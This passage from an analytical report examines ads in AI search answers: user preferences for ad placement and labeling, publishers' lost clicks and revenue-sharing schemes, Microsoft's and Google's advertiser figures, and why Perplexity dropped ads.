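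A statistical model turned the choices into a score for each position. The four scores add up to 1, so 0.25 apiece would mean that people had no preference. The ratio between two scores gives the odds that people would pick one position over the other, leaving aside ties and the order in which they saw the two versions. These are the scores for overall preference, with the figures for "early" worked out from the other three:

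| Position of the ad | With label | Without label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.176 | 0.132 |
| Early in the answer | 0.208 | 0.235 |
| Late in the answer | 0.252 | 0.352 |
| After the answer | 0.364 | 0.281 |

People preferred the ad late in the answer when it was unlabeled. When it was labeled, they preferred it after the answer, by odds of 0.364 to 0.252, or about 59 times in 100. A label makes an ad that could otherwise pass as part of the answer interrupt it.

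Labeled ads placed after the answer also had the highest score for likely clicks, 0.369. If real users behave the same way, a company would lose no clicks by keeping labeled ads out of the text. This would favor Copilot's arrangement over both Google's Highlighted Answers and the ads that Bing's AI Mode now shows above its answers, the position people liked least.

The evidence for that is thin, though. Ai and colleagues asked people which ad they would click if they had to click one, and nobody clicked anything. A real user can ignore both, and an ad at the end is easy to ignore. The ads were short passages of text, typically 25 words, not product cards with pictures and prices. Twelve people made all the judgments. The researchers checked that the results held up when they split the conversations into random halves, but they did not report a similar check on the people, so a different twelve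 might disagree. The study also can't show whether people notice a label, because the researchers told them to look for the ad.

### What users and critics said

In January 2026, the polling company Ipsos asked Americans about ads in AI search results. *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more* reports that 63% said ads would make them trust the results less, and 36% said ads would simplify their shopping. The poll surveyed 1,085 adults and had a margin of error of ±3.6 percentage points, according to EMARKETER's *Ads in AI Search Results Would Undermine Trust* (2026).

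Ipsos asked people to predict how they would react to ads, because OpenAI was about to put them in ChatGPT. But many of Tang's participants trusted a chatbot full of ads as long as they didn't recognize the ads, and objected once they did. Both results make sense if people dislike ads in AI answers but often fail to notice them. In that case, a company can't assume that users are content because they don't complain. Perplexity, which depended more than the others on users who wanted to get away from ads, later dropped its own over concerns about trust.

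The best-known complaint about Google came on May 25, 2026, less than a week after it announced Highlighted Answers. Juozas Kaziukenas, an entrepreneur in New York, had told AI Mode, "I want to buy a new coffee maker." The reply recommended several, citing reviewers such as Serious Eats, and included a paid one in the middle of the list. The paid one had the same layout as the rest, with a picture, price and star rating, plus the small "Sponsored" tag. Kaziukenas posted a screenshot on LinkedIn and accused Google of breaking AI's biggest promise to users. Google says that ads don't influence its answers, but Kaziukenas argued that putting an ad in the middle of an answer affects how people read the answer.

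Analyst Debra Aho Williamson noticed that the text under the ad seemed to come from the AI, not the advertiser. Williamson found that mixture the troubling part, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026). Reed Donaldson, who works in marketing, defended Google, saying that ads are everywhere and that Google pushes irrelevant ones down the list. Neither MediaPost nor PPC Land, which also covered the post, included a reply from Google.

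Donaldson has a point, since a relevant ad for a coffee maker may well help someone who wants one. But relevance also makes an ad harder to tell apart from the recommendations around it, so users will depend more on that small tag as Google gets better at matching ads to questions. Kaziukenas's claim is harder to settle because none of the three experiments tested whether a labeled ad in a list changes what people think of the unpaid products next to it. Google could find out by showing some users the same list without the ad, but it has not published such a test.

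## What publishers and advertisers were promised and what they got

AI search companies need publishers for the text their answers draw on and advertisers for income. Microsoft and Perplexity each suggested that ads in AI answers could also earn money for publishers. Microsoft and Google told advertisers that the ads would reach receptive people.

### Why a lost click costs a publisher money

Most free websites depend on money from the ads they show to visitors, many of whom arrive from a search engine. A site that earns $20 per thousand visits and gets 100,000 visits a month from Google makes $2,000 a month from those visits. If half of those people get what they need from an AI answer and don't visit the site, it loses $1,000 a month, even if the answer came from its own article. A stain remover ad that would have run beside that article can now run beside Google's summary of it.

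DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the UK competition regulator that its click-through rates fell by as much as 89% in 2025, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). If the example site lost that share of its clicks on every search, it would earn $220 a month. But 89% is the worst case, and a publisher that wants a regulator to act has reason to emphasize it. There is less doubt that clicks fell, since a study that tracked more than 1,000 users also found that Google's AI search sends fewer clicks, according to *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026).

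### Microsoft's idea of sharing ad revenue

On March 29, 2023, seven weeks after Bing Chat launched, Microsoft published Mehdi's *Driving more traffic and value to publishers from the new Bing*. Mehdi wrote that early data showed Bing sending publishers more traffic, and suggested ways to help them further. Hovering over a publisher's link might show more links to the same site. Licensed articles might appear next to an answer and lead readers to Microsoft Start, a news service where Microsoft already shared ad revenue. Microsoft was also "exploring" putting ads in the chat, to "share the ad revenue with partners whose content contributed to the chat response".

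This last idea would have paid publishers for being used as a source, whether or not anyone visited their sites. But it applied only to Microsoft Start partners, a group of more than 7,500 brands.

Some press coverage presented the idea as a commitment. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft confirms it’s testing ads in Bing Chat* (2023) reported that publishers would get a share, and Marketing Dive reported that Microsoft was already experimenting with ways to do it. Mehdi had not promised a percentage or a date, and there is no sign that Microsoft ever carried out the idea.

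In February 2026 Microsoft introduced a marketplace where publishers can license their work to companies that build AI products, which it described in *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026). Publishers set the terms, keep ownership and get reports on how AI products use their content. The Associated Press, Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines and Vox Media were among those that helped design it, and Copilot was the first customer. The announcement does not mention a share of ad revenue. Microsoft was also gloomier in it than in Mehdi's post, writing that the old exchange, in which publishers opened their pages and search engines sent readers, "does not translate cleanly to an AI-first world".

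A license may suit some publishers better than a share of ad revenue. One of Microsoft's examples is a user who asks whether two medications interact. A reliable source matters a great deal there, but the answer might carry no ads, and then a share of ad revenue would pay the publisher nothing. But with a license, someone has to decide what each use of a source is worth. In Digiday's *Nikhil Kolar, vp Microsoft AI scales its ‘click-to-sign’ publisher AI content marketplace*, Kolar said that buyers would "pay for demonstrated value". An irreplaceable source might be worth much more than a sports score. Microsoft had not settled on a pricing model, and it had negotiated the pilot contracts one by one. It both runs the marketplace and buys from it, so publishers will want to know who measures the value.

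### Perplexity's publisher program

Perplexity made a firmer offer in July 2024, when it announced a program with six partners: *Time*, *Der Spiegel*, *Fortune*, *Entrepreneur*, *The Texas Tribune* and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com. Perplexity would pay news publishers directly, which Nieman Lab described as a path Google search had not taken. According to Search Engine Land, when an answer used a partner's content, the partner would receive a "double-digit percentage" of the ad revenue. That could mean anything from 10% to 99%. Partners also got free access to Perplexity's models and a year of its paid service for their employees.

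The program therefore needed ads, which Perplexity did not yet have. When Perplexity launched them that November, it argued that subscriptions alone could not pay for a lasting revenue-sharing program.

Less than a year later, in August 2025, Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a subscription that includes access to publishers' content, and set aside $42.5 million for early partners. In Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* (2025), Jessica Chan, Perplexity's head of publisher partnerships, explained that the money would come from Comet Plus and the company's existing Pro and Max subscriptions. Publishers would later receive 80% of all Comet Plus revenue. PPC Land reported that CNN and Condé Nast were among the publishers that signed up.

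The terms were much better for publishers than a share of the ads. But Comet Plus was a small product, and Axios pointed out that it would need many users before publishers saw much money from their 80%. The $42.5 million was the amount set aside, not the amount paid out. Perplexity had found this other way to fund its publishers about two months before it stopped accepting new advertisers.

### Google and the publishers

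Google has announced no general program for sharing revenue from ads in AI answers with the sites those answers draw on. By October 2026 it was running licensing pilots and testing payments to publishers, according to Abu-Fadel. However, the license fees are not a share of ad revenue, and the pilots leave out most of those sites.

Publishers complain about lost ad income as well as lost readers. In late 2025 AdExchanger, a trade publication about online advertising, compared publishers to "active volcanoes" and noted that their complaints did not come up when Alphabet discussed its results that October. In that discussion, Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said that AI Max had opened up "billions of net-new queries" to advertisers. The company also said that AI Overviews earned money at about the same rate as ordinary search.

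If both accounts are right, Google's income per search stayed roughly the same after AI Overviews arrived, while publishers' income per search fell. Google can replace a lost ad slot with a new one in or around the answer, but publishers can show ads only to people who reach their sites.

### Microsoft's figures for advertisers

Microsoft has given advertisers the most specific numbers. In October 2024 Microsoft reported that click-through rates in Copilot were 69% higher than in traditional search, and conversion rates 76% higher. A conversion is whatever the advertiser wants from a click, usually a sale or a sign-up. If both figures describe the same ads, the combined effect is large:

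1.69 × 1.76 ≈ 2.97

An ad would produce nearly three times as many sales in Copilot for every thousand times it appeared.

The comparison covers "lower funnel" ad types, meaning ads aimed at people close to buying. Microsoft took the data from its own systems for June to August 2024 and did not publish the underlying rates. The figures also predate Copilot's redesign, so they aren't evidence that the current design works.

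They also can't show that the placement caused the difference, because nobody assigned people to Copilot or to search at random. Someone who discusses running shoes with an assistant for five minutes may already be nearer to a purchase than someone who types "running shoes" into a search box. With made-up numbers, a difference of that kind is enough to produce results much like Microsoft's. Suppose that in both products 7% of people who are ready to buy click on an ad, compared with 2% of people who are just looking. Suppose also that one in ten of the ready buyers who click makes a purchase, and nobody else does. The only difference is who uses each product:

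| For 10,000 people who see the ad | Traditional search | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to buy | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Just looking | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Clicks | 300 | 500 |
| Sales | 14 | 42 |
| Click-through rate | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| Conversion rate | 4.7% | 8.4% |

The click-through rate is 67% higher in Copilot and the conversion rate is 80% higher, although the ad has the same effect on each kind of person in both places.

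An advertiser might be happy to reach ready buyers anywhere, but some of them would have bought anyway, or would have clicked on the same company's ad in Bing an hour later. Microsoft's data make this plausible, since the number of shopping and research "journeys" that included both Copilot and traditional search grew 85% in a year. To find out how many sales the ads added, Microsoft would have to hide them from a random group of Copilot users and compare that group's purchases with those of users who saw the ads.

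### What Google's advertisers can see

Google gives advertisers less information. It does not report results for ads in AI answers separately, so a shop can't tell whether clicks from AI Mode lead to sales more or less often than other clicks, and can't adjust its bids to match.

*Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, advertisers could not opt out of AI Mode separately. Cautious advertisers could once keep their ads out of the text of AI Overviews by using only exact and phrase match keywords. Google's recent rule change has mostly removed that option, because it covers queries with direct commercial intent, which these advertisers are most likely to bid on.

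In November 2025 Adthena, which sells search advertising data and services to advertisers, examined 25,000 Google results pages and found 13 ads in AI answers, or about one in every 1,900 pages. With so few ads, chance alone could have moved the count to anywhere between about 7 and 22, and the result also depends on which searches Adthena ran. Adthena has an interest in persuading advertisers that they need outside monitoring, though such a low figure does little to promote the ads themselves. The ads were apparently still rare more than a year after Google launched them in AI Overviews. The count predates Google's expansion in 2026, so it is weak evidence of how common they are now.

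### AI Mode earns less than ordinary search

On October 28, 2026, Alphabet named AI Mode as one reason its search revenue growth had slowed to 12%, from 17% in the previous quarter. It did not disclose how much less AI Mode earns than ordinary search. Schindler also blamed currency movements and changes in advertiser spending, according to TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026).

Schindler defended AI Mode by saying that many of its queries were "upper funnel", from people early in deciding what to buy, and that most were "incremental", meaning searches people would not otherwise have made. Extra searches can't reduce search revenue, even if they earn nothing. AI Mode can reduce it only if some of its queries replace ordinary searches that would have earned more. Schindler's claim that "the majority" were incremental doesn't rule this out, because the remaining minority could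 be large enough to lower revenue.

Microsoft's strong results in Copilot are compatible with Google's weak earnings from AI Mode because the two companies measured different things. Microsoft reported what happened when an ad of a certain type appeared, while Alphabet was describing income across all queries, including those with no ads. An ad can therefore do well for the advertiser even if the company selling it earns less overall. For example, if an assistant shows half as many ads as a search page and each gets 69% more clicks, it gets about 15% fewer clicks in total.

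Google's remedy is to bring ads in AI Mode "to more users and more queries", but some advertisers are moving money elsewhere. Marshall Evans, who runs search ads for small businesses, cut one client's monthly search ad spending from $2,000 to $500 over a year and moved money to Reddit and streaming services such as Tubi. Landymore (2026), in *Google’s Embrace of AI Is Backfiring Spectacularly*, took the case from *The New York Times*. It illustrates the complaint that AI answers push ordinary ads out of sight, but Evans's client can't be typical, because Google's search revenue was still growing by 12%. Landymore also notes that search ads fell below half of Alphabet's revenue for the first time. A large part of the reason is that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled.

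### Why Perplexity gave up ads

Perplexity lacked Google's advertisers and traffic, and it earned little from sponsored questions and the display ads beside its answers. It stopped taking on new advertisers in October 2025. In February 2026, its executives said this was because ads make users start to doubt everything they read.

"We are in the accuracy business," a Perplexity executive said, Search Engine Land reported. By then Perplexity had more than 100 million users and about $200 million in annualized revenue, and it described subscriptions, which ran from $20 to $200 a month, as its core business. It had also added shopping features without taking a cut of the sales. That supports the executive's explanation, because commissions, like ads, would have given Perplexity a reason to favor one product over another.

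However, Perplexity's promises at the launch suggest that it already knew ads could damage trust. It learned afterwards how little the ads earned. Brands that sell groceries or job listings want to reach people asking about those things, and only a small part of Perplexity's 100 million weekly queries can have been about either. Google offered advertisers far more searches, through campaigns they were already running.

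Some rough arithmetic suggests how the two explanations fit together. Suppose Perplexity had shown a paid question with one query in ten and charged $50 per thousand showings, a high price for an online ad. At its launch traffic, that would have brought in:

10 million × 52 ÷ 1,000 × $50 = $26 million a year

This equals 13% of its later revenue. If all of that revenue came from subscriptions, ads on this scale would have been worth keeping unless they drove away more than about one subscriber in eight. Few companies would expect to lose that many over a labeled question. If the ads had earned a tenth as much, losing one subscriber in 77 would have wiped out the gain, and a loss of that size is much more plausible.

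The executives may well have been sincere about trust, but their argument was convincing only because the ads earned so little. Google faces the same doubts from users but has far more ad income to weigh against them. Most of its users also search for free, so they have no subscription to cancel if they trust it a little less.
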